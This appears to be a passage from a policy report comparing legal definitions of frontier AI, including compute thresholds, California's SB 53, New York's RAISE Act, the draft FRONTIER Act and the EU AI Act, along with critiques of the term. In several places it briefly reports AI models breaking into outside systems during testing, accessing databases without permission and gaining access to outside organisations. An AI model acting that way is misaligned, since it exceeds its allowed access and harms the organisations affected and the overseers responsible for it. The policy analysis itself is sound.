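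The $500 million revenue threshold has a similar weakness. It spares small firms and universities paperwork they could hardly afford, but revenue doesn't measure what a company can build. A well-funded start-up with an extremely capable model and no customers would have to publish only the shorter report.

### New York and Illinois follow California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished its own law. The act used a similar threshold, with a minimum cost of $100 million, and also covered some distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. According to the Center for Data Innovation, amendments in March 2026 replaced the act's definition with California's, removing both the minimum cost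 and the clause on distillation. The law became slightly broader without the minimum cost, but it no longer covers models that only the distillation clause had included.

| Measure | What it covers | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Models above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the federal government | No new penalty |
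| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train, and some fine-tuned versions of them | Safety protocol, ability to shut down, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat |
| SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | Models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish model reports; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
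| RAISE Act (New York, amended 2026, in force from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with 72 hours to report an incident | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law, SB 315, which uses the same definition as California's. All three laws are based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

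A $1 million fine is small for these companies, at less than 0.2% of any large frontier developer's yearly revenue. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation by the developer of a $100 million model. The protection for employees may do more to make companies comply. In California, large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally and share the reports with directors and officers at least quarterly, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

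Other states could still adopt different rules. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that has no compute threshold and would cover any developer that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. The libertarian foundation feared that five or ten more definitions would make compliance very complicated, and thought that SB 53 might serve as a common model despite its flaws.

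### How to count to 10^26

A developer can estimate the compute for pretraining with a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To predict each token, the program uses every parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

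Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is less than two-fifths of the American threshold of 10^26 but nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25. To reach the American threshold, Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens, or a model with about 1.07 trillion parameters on the same amount of text.

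Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those belong in the formula. A trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion parameters per token needs about as much compute for each token as a 50-billion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters. A model's advertised size can therefore be a poor guide to whether the law covers it.

The formula leaves out training after pretraining, and the legal texts differ in how they treat it. Biden's order didn't specify whether later training counted. SB 1047 treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a separate case, covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. SB 53 adds together the operations used in the original training run, any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and other material modifications. This is an improvement because reinforcement learning,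 which rewards a model for good answers, has become a major part of training.

The California rule handles some shortcuts well and others badly. If a company removes some parameters from a model above the compute threshold to make it cheaper to run, the smaller version is still a frontier model because the original training counts. If an outside firm does the same to an open model, the model is covered, but the firm isn't a frontier developer because it hasn't used enough compute itself.

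Distillation is harder to fit into a compute threshold. If a developer uses a large model to write five trillion tokens of training text for a new model with 40 billion parameters, training the new model takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, little more than 1% of the threshold. Yet the new model may gain much of the large model's ability. The most natural reading of SB 53 leaves out the compute used to train the large model, because the new model is not a modification of it. New York's original law tried to close this gap.

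### Ordinary models above the line

The threshold can fail by covering too many models. It covered none when Biden chose it, but every year more companies can afford that much compute. The Center for Data Innovation cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 above 10^25.

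By 2030 many of these models would be several years behind the leaders. The Center for Data Innovation calls the result a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. The problem is fairly mild under the state laws, because a small developer only has to publish a report. It would be much more serious if the laws required an audit or a licence.

Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which would cover only models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. It would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. This would keep the category small but exclude any model that became dangerous with much less compute than the largest run. In 2026 it became clear that such efficient models were common.

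### Leading models below the line

Some of the Claude models that Anthropic trained in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

The forum user backslashN noted that Anthropic had confirmed its figure included reinforcement learning and other later training. On that basis, the models would fall below California's threshold even under the state's broad way of counting. A commenter replied that Anthropic had written "most", so its strongest models might have used more. The threshold may still cover the best model at a given moment but miss several of the next best.

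SB 53 partly addresses the problem of capable models trained below its compute threshold, because its duties apply to companies. A company that has trained one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer must have a framework. But the framework and reports cover only its frontier models, so the law doesn't require the company to publish anything about a very capable model trained with less compute.

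The clause dropped from SB 1047 would probably have covered these models, because they surely perform at least as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The state Senate had approved that test before the bill's critics asked for changes.

As an example of the gap, McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone meant the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into outside systems during testing. If he is right, a law about catastrophic AI risk failed to cover one of the clearest warnings so far. He acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data, so OpenAI or officials would need to confirm his claim.

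*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The index combines tests run under different conditions, so small differences mean little. Still, the pattern suggests that training after pretraining can add a great deal of capability.

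A model's abilities also depend on how much compute it uses when someone runs it. A reasoning model may write 100,000 tokens of working before it answers, while an older model wrote 1,000. This takes roughly a hundred times the compute, but none of it counts towards the 10^26 threshold because training has finished. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the amount of compute AI agents use affects how difficult a task they can solve. Earlier in 2026, the institute's results had suggested that models can do more in cyber tasks than they show under modest compute limits.

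### Compute as a first filter, and the alternatives

Lawmakers keep using compute because it is practical. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the amount can be known before training, officials can verify it, and it is easier to measure and harder to manipulate than most other signs of capability. The institute's main worry is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that rules built on layers of proxies tend to drift away from their purpose.

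A compute threshold is therefore best defended as a first filter that officials use to decide which models to examine. False alarms are acceptable if they lead only to a closer look, but not if they automatically trigger drastic measures. By this standard, 10^26 operations is a reasonable trigger for a duty to publish, but a poor basis for deciding that a model is dangerous. It is an even worse basis for deciding that a model is safe, which is in effect what lawmakers do when they exempt models below the threshold.

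One response is to lower the training compute threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish said this might burden Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently and would have more models covered. The recommendation is more credible because it may work against the company's own interests.

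The lower threshold would cover more models. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, reports that at least 30 had crossed 10^25 by June 2025. At 2024 prices, training a model at that threshold would have cost roughly $10 million, a tenth of the cost at 10^26 and within many start-ups' budgets. In October 2026, when a draft federal bill by Anthropic used the 10^25 threshold, David Sacks, the adviser who had praised the White House accord, warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (*Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 24/7 Wall St., 2026). A revenue threshold would answer much of his objection as long as nobody lowers it, although a start-up that grew quickly would still become subject to the rules.

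Others want lawmakers to define frontier models by what they can do. Sexton calls compute a workable proxy but would let experts adjust the threshold and designate models by capability. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, develop a definition in consultation with industry and update it regularly.

Capability is closer to what the public cares about, but developers can't test a model until they have at least partly trained it, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. The British findings on compute add to this problem, because a model could fall below a legal limit when given an hour to reason and exceed it when given a day. A capability law would have to specify the test conditions as carefully as the limit.

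The remaining option is to regulate companies. Michigan's bill does this by selecting developers according to their spending, and the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 critique of regulating models or uses also favoured rules for large developers. Such a law would cover all of a developer's work, including efficient models, distilled models and systems used only internally. It would miss a small group that built something dangerous cheaply, but so does a compute threshold. For the few companies that now lead the field, a company test looks like the better first filter, with capability tests to decide which of their models need the most attention. SB 53 already partly takes this approach, and could go further if its reporting duties applied to a large developer's most capable models regardless of compute.

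Anthropic has proposed something similar, though for deciding when developers should slow down. Kaplan made the proposal in response to a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that each company set limits based partly on pretraining loss. Anthropic would combine several measurements, which a legislature could also use: the finished model's abilities, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new systems AI already does. Under Anthropic's proposal, independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes.

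### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In February The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework's wording didn't require the safeguards in that case. Under SB 53 the attorney general could take such a dispute to court, whereas before 2026 OpenAI would only have been accused of breaking a promise. The outcome would still depend on a framework that OpenAI wrote and can revise if it publishes its reasons.

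There is still little evidence of how well the law works. A developer must report an incident within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, and large developers can send confidential assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to LexBlog. From January 2027, that office must publish an anonymized yearly summary of incidents, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The attorney general will do the same for whistleblower reports. The first review of the law's definitions is also due in 2027, and after Anthropic's disclosure the Department of Technology will find it hard to leave the 10^26 threshold unchanged.

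*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's SB 53, found that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed had since been documented. Models had discovered and exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission. The report treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later rules. It lists questions that California still has to settle, including which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports by importance. It also calls for more outside testing and a plan for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

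Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report and helped write the Carnegie one, now works at Anthropic, and another of the Carnegie writers has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services. The state benefits from that expertise, but the same small group is designing, assessing and working under the rules.

AEI considers compulsory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. California's government already wants to go further, and on 18 November 2026 Newsom's office announced next steps towards compulsory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). SB 53 deliberately left such standards out, so adopting them would move the state back towards the kind of regulation that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

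### Bills in Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which defines a frontier model as California does. On 23 July 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced part of the draft as a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill, H.R. 9925, is called the FRONTIER Act, short for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting.

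According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill keeps the 10^26 threshold but lets officials change it by regulation. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework much like California's and report safety incidents, and state attorneys general could request those reports. The largest developers would also have to hire independent auditors licensed by the Department of Commerce. The 2023 debate was about licensing developers themselves. Licensing auditors instead is a less burdensome way to get some of the same scrutiny, and it gives the government no direct veto over a release.

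The power to change the threshold is a clear advantage over the state laws, provided that Congress grants it explicitly. American courts have become less willing to let agencies stretch old statutes to cover new problems, and the Institute for Law & AI cites this as a reason to consider updates when drafting a definition. An agency with explicit permission to replace 10^26 with a better test is in a stronger legal position than one relying on vague wording.

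In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September. After the Hugging Face incident, he also wanted the bill to include new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but by 17 September none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

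Anthropic's draft bill became public a month later. Sacks thought it covered too many companies, while safety advocates thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators under the bill would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to reword that provision.

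The hardest question in these negotiations is whether a federal law should replace the state ones. A single standard would spare companies conflicting definitions, but the benefit is smaller than it would have been in 2025 because three states already use nearly the same definition. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. For now the federal government has only voluntary arrangements, such as the accord of September 2026.

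## The European Union's choice of systemic risk

The European Union legally required developers to test their most capable AI models earlier than any American state did. The AI Act of 2024 calls these "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" rather than "frontier" models, but its definition closely resembles the one the British government wrote for the Bletchley summit. EU officials had originally designed the Act to regulate uses of AI, and in late 2023 three of the largest member states tried to keep binding rules for models out of it.

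### How models entered the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and placed its heaviest duties on high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing. For chatbot providers, the main duty was to tell users they were talking to a machine, and most other systems had no new requirements. A company's duties depended on the "intended purpose" it had given its system, but a model like GPT-3 had no single purpose.

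National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, tried to fill this gap in 2022 by adding "general purpose AI systems" to the text. The position they agreed that December, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, still based the rules for these systems on their possible uses. A system that customers might put to a high-risk use would have had to meet some of the requirements for high-risk systems, with the Commission working out the details later. The developer could have avoided these requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions.

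The European Parliament went further in June 2023. It borrowed the term "foundation model", with a definition close to Stanford's, and wanted developers of all such models to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers would also have had to check their training data for bias and register their models. These duties would have applied to the model itself, regardless of how capable it was.

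Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, then proposed tiered rules that were stricter for more powerful models. This brought the European negotiations close to the idea of frontier AI while Britain was preparing its summit.

### What France, Germany and Italy objected to

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against statutory rules for foundation models. They argued that the AI Act regulated the application of AI, where the risks lay, and not the technology, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that they also didn't want to introduce "untested norms".

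France, Germany and Italy instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would publish technical data sheets with information about their models, the intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe, and a European body would write guidelines. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no penalties at first.

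The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the three governments' position to pressure from their own AI companies. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were building foundation models and hoped to compete with American developers. Critics objected that nobody outside a company would check whether it followed its code. AI experts warned in an open letter to the German government on 28 November that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a historic failure.

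The governments had some reason to be cautious about untested rules, since few reliable tests for dangerous capabilities existed in 2023. Their argument about where the risks lie is weaker, because usually only the developer can fix a model that hospitals or banks rent. Under the joint paper, a developer that failed to do so would have faced no penalty, at least initially.

The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules, and negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. Parliament got binding duties with fines, while the three governments got a code that companies could follow to show compliance, and the heaviest duties applied only to a small upper tier. The drafters put the new rules in a separate part, numbered "Title VIIIA" in an early version of the text (Algolia's *Article 52b*), so the original rules about uses remained largely intact.

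The term "systemic risk" was already familiar in EU policymaking. Banking regulators use it for failures that could spread through the financial system, and the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 had applied it to the largest online platforms. That may be why negotiators preferred it to "frontier".

### How a model qualifies

The Act starts with the broad category of general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into many products. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, images or video.

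The upper tier depends on "high-impact capabilities". The European Commission's edition of *Article 3* defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition is therefore relative to the state of the art, and its wording is almost the same as the Bletchley Declaration's.

Under Article 51, a model enters the tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once its total training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission can also add a model by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

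Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the first condition or the developer learns that it will, which can happen before training ends. In the notification, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the tier.

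Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, for example, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so EU law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. Meta could contest that presumption by pointing out that many models were far better by late 2026. The Center for Data Innovation likewise describes the right of rebuttal as a chance to show that a model's capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models. Under California's law, a developer has no such argument once a model has crossed the compute threshold.

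The two laws differ more in the opposite case. If a developer matched the best models with only 5 × 10^24 operations, its model would fall outside California's definition but inside the European one, because in Europe compute creates only a presumption. This makes the AI Act better suited to the efficient models of 2026. But Article 51 refers to "indicators and benchmarks" without naming any, so a developer that used fewer than 10^25 operations could plausibly claim not to have known that its model matched the best.

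Read literally, the capability test covers only the most capable model and any that match it. By June 2025, the compute presumption covered 33 models from 12 developers, according to an Epoch AI count that Rijo cites. Most of these could not have matched the best model of mid-2025. The presumption therefore mainly shifts the burden of proof, because the developer of an older model has to show that it doesn't match the leading one, without officials first having to show that it is dangerous.

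The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that a training run at the systemic-risk threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and said that only a handful of companies had models in the systemic-risk tier.

### Designation and changes to the threshold

The Commission can designate models whose risks have little to do with being the most advanced. *CHAPTER V*, a guide to the Act by the law firm Hannes Snellman, lists factors the Commission weighs, including the quality and size of the training data, the number of business and individual users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission says a model behind the state of the art might still pose a systemic risk because of its reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent).

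A model used by thousands of companies could remain in the systemic-risk tier because of its reach, even after rivals overtake it. This partly answers the usual objection that state-of-the-art definitions stop covering such models. The model's developer could ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but would need new reasons.

The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure and add benchmarks to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. It does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. This power is more useful than that of California's officials, who can only recommend a new definition to the legislature. But the Commission hadn't changed the figure by 27 July 2026, the date of its current edition of the Act.

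### The duties

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and have a policy for complying with copyright law, with some exceptions for open models. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming);
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it;
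- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyber-attack.

Companies had promised much of this at Seoul, and the AI Act makes it law. The Act has no equivalent of their promise to stop development when safeguards can't reduce a risk far enough. Companies don't need a licence to release a model, but the European Commission can intervene later. According to the Commission, it can demand information or access to a model, order a company to reduce risks, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

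### From systemic risk to four named risks

The Act defines systemic risk broadly, covering foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale through products built on a model. Examples in the Act's introductory text include easier weapons development, loss of control, harmful discrimination and large-scale disinformation.

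Such a definition doesn't tell an engineer what to test. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which thirteen independent experts drew up and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, was meant to do that. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk, and it names four risks:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents;
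2. loss of control;
3. cyber-attacks;
4. harmful manipulation.

This list is close to the three areas on which the Frontier Model Forum's members had loosely agreed, plus manipulation, and it matches the main headings of Google DeepMind's framework. It doesn't include discrimination. Under the chapter, developers should also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But while every signatory has to assess the four named risks, a developer has to assess discrimination only if it concludes that its own model poses a systemic risk of that kind.

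A developer would have a credible legal argument for not treating discrimination as a systemic risk. The Act requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models, and much weaker systems, such as the COMPAS scoring tool, have also discriminated. The counterargument is that a bias in one leading model can pass to thousands of products at once, which is the kind of spread the Act describes.

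*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company complies with the Act. The Code still matters in practice because the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow it. A company that signs can therefore expect most of the Commission's questions to be about the four risks.

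### Who signed, and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, now lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, accepting a code backed by legal duties and fines less than two years after their governments had resisted such rules. Many of the other signatories are smaller firms for which the safety chapter has little immediate relevance.

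xAI signed only the safety chapter. It accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", according to TechInformed, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused the whole Code, which it considered too restrictive, and said Europe was going "down the wrong path". It also argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

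Companies that refuse to sign the Code must still follow the law. Meta has to assess and reduce systemic risks and satisfy the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) explained that signatories receive legal certainty, which Meta gives up. Its complaint about legal uncertainty is therefore a slightly odd reason for refusing, although a company that thinks the Code demands too much may prefer to argue its case under the Act alone.

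### What the name changed

The name "systemic risk" made little difference to which models the EU set out to cover. The EU's capability test is the British one in different words, and its compute presumption follows the American approach with a threshold ten times lower. Most of the companies covered also made promises at the White House and in Seoul.

The EU's choice of "systemic risk" affects which harms the law can cover. A biased model that led employers to reject qualified applicants would fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, however many people it affected. Under the AI Act, the Commission could at least argue that such a model posed a systemic risk to fundamental rights, without waiting for a new statute. The Code makes such an argument less likely in practice, but it can't remove fundamental rights from the Act's definition.

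The name "systemic risk" also allows officials to consider how widely people use a model. Their power to designate models because of their reach fits "systemic" much better than "frontier," because "systemic" suggests how far a failure would spread, while "frontier" suggests a model's position relative to its competitors.

### Two timetables

Under the original timetable, the Commission's powers over general-purpose models and the main rules for high-risk uses were both due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed only the high-risk rules.

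| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
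| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay is sixteen months for high-risk uses and a year for AI inside regulated products. Some systems will have longer. If a company puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules won't apply to it unless someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

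Legislators said the postponement was needed because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up supervisory authorities, which together would have made compliance too expensive. These problems affected general-purpose models less, because their developers already had the Code to work from and the Commission supervises them itself instead of relying on 27 national governments. Supervising a dozen developers is also simpler than supervising every employer, bank and police force that uses AI.

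The same package added rules about how AI is used. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems whose makers failed to take reasonable precautions against producing such material.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office spent a year talking to developers before it could punish any of them, and it still prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Omnibus also gave the office more to do, including supervising many AI products whose makers also developed the underlying models.

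On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, had found the earlier supervision very cooperative and thought the office now expected companies to have their documents ready.

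By October, the office was using these powers to question companies about the summer's hacking incidents, asking OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic about a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), officials had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

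Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that some question how far the Commission's powers extend. The Act's wording supports both sides. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, which could exclude an unreleased model that escapes during a test. But Article 55 requires companies to deal with systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, and that duty would mean little if it began only on release.

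## Whether the term displaced AI ethics in regulation

By autumn 2026 the European Union was enforcing its rules for the most capable AI models but had postponed its rules for AI in hiring, credit and policing. Critics of the term "frontier AI" had warned since 2023 that governments would neglect present harms in this way. They also objected that the word "frontier" flatters companies, that those companies had set the agenda, and that the word makes flawed products look advanced. Any of these other objections could be right even if the term never prevented a law against discrimination.

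### What the word suggests

Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argues for rejecting the name "frontier AI" because a frontier suggests progress and conquest. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) connects the word to the settlement of the American West, which the historian Frederick Jackson Turner made central to the national story in 1893. Historians did not generally acknowledge how disastrous that expansion was until the past thirty years or so. The essay argues that the idea of land "up for grabs" gave people a "permission structure" for exploitation, and that the same could happen with AI.

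Regulators usually give dangerous things names that warn people, such as "hazardous" chemicals or "high-risk" uses, but "frontier" is closer to a compliment. A company can advertise that it is subject to frontier rules, which it would not do if the word were "hazardous". Brigitte Nerlich, who traced the phrase's early uses, compared it on Making Science Public to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, because the phrase can mean pioneering or dangerous.

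That ambiguity makes the word's effect on policy hard to predict. There is little evidence that the flattering name has made officials more lenient. California's legislature used it for companies that the state can fine. Researchers have mostly kept using it too. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* notes Helfrich's criticism but still uses the term, with a definition based on the state of the art.

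### Who chose the subject

Jack Stilgoe was wrong about who coined the phrase, but his main complaint was that industry had set the agenda for the Bletchley summit. He called the risks on that agenda "mostly imaginary" and wanted a discussion of people's actual hopes and fears. Making Science Public also quotes Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI at the University of Sheffield, who pointed to research showing that systems used in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance were inaccurate and prejudiced. He argued that looking for risks that might never exist distracts from these problems.

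On 30 October more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners made a similar case in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists many of the signatories, including Amnesty International, Privacy International, Mozilla and trade union confederations with tens of millions of members. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that concentrated on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They pointed instead to things already happening, such as algorithms firing workers, lenders profiling applicants by postcode and police relying on discredited methods of predicting crime.

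The letter argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations" for managing future ones. This is a good argument, because a regulator that has learned to inspect hiring tools already has some of the staff, legal powers and experience it would need for a stronger model.

The complaint about who attended has held up better than the complaint that the risks were speculative. Unions and rights groups have a stake in how much risk society accepts, whether from biased loan decisions or engineered viruses, and the Trades Union Congress said they had been denied proper representation. But some dangers that sounded remote in 2023 arrived quickly. Within three years, models under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems, though this is far less serious than human extinction.

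Critics found other places to speak. The AI Fringe (2023), a series of public events in London and elsewhere that week, was meant to widen the discussion beyond frontier AI. Stilgoe took part in an event on subjects including workers' rights, policing and the climate. The series gave the AI ethics agenda an audience, but governments negotiated their declaration at Bletchley.

### The objection from safety engineering

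Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology objected to the label based on his expertise in system safety, the study of accidents in complex systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants. In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he called a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. He used "safety-washing" to mean giving a product a reputation for safety that it hasn't earned.

His argument starts from how engineers show that something is safe. They establish what a system must do and must never do, then check the design against those requirements. The list is fairly short for a railway signal, but nobody can write one for a model that its developer sells for almost any purpose. Software makes it easy to build things so complex that nobody fully understands what they should do, a general problem that Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, called the "curse of flexibility".

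*AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024), which Dobbe co-wrote, applied this to the way companies train chatbots. In the usual method, people rank a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This can make the answers more polite and harder to misuse, but it can't show that a hospital or a benefits office will use them safely, which also depends on the staff, the procedures and the people affected. The researchers were worried that policymakers were adopting the term "frontier model", because it could make flawed products seem normal while the public in effect tested them. A later version, *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, recommends smaller models built for limited purposes.

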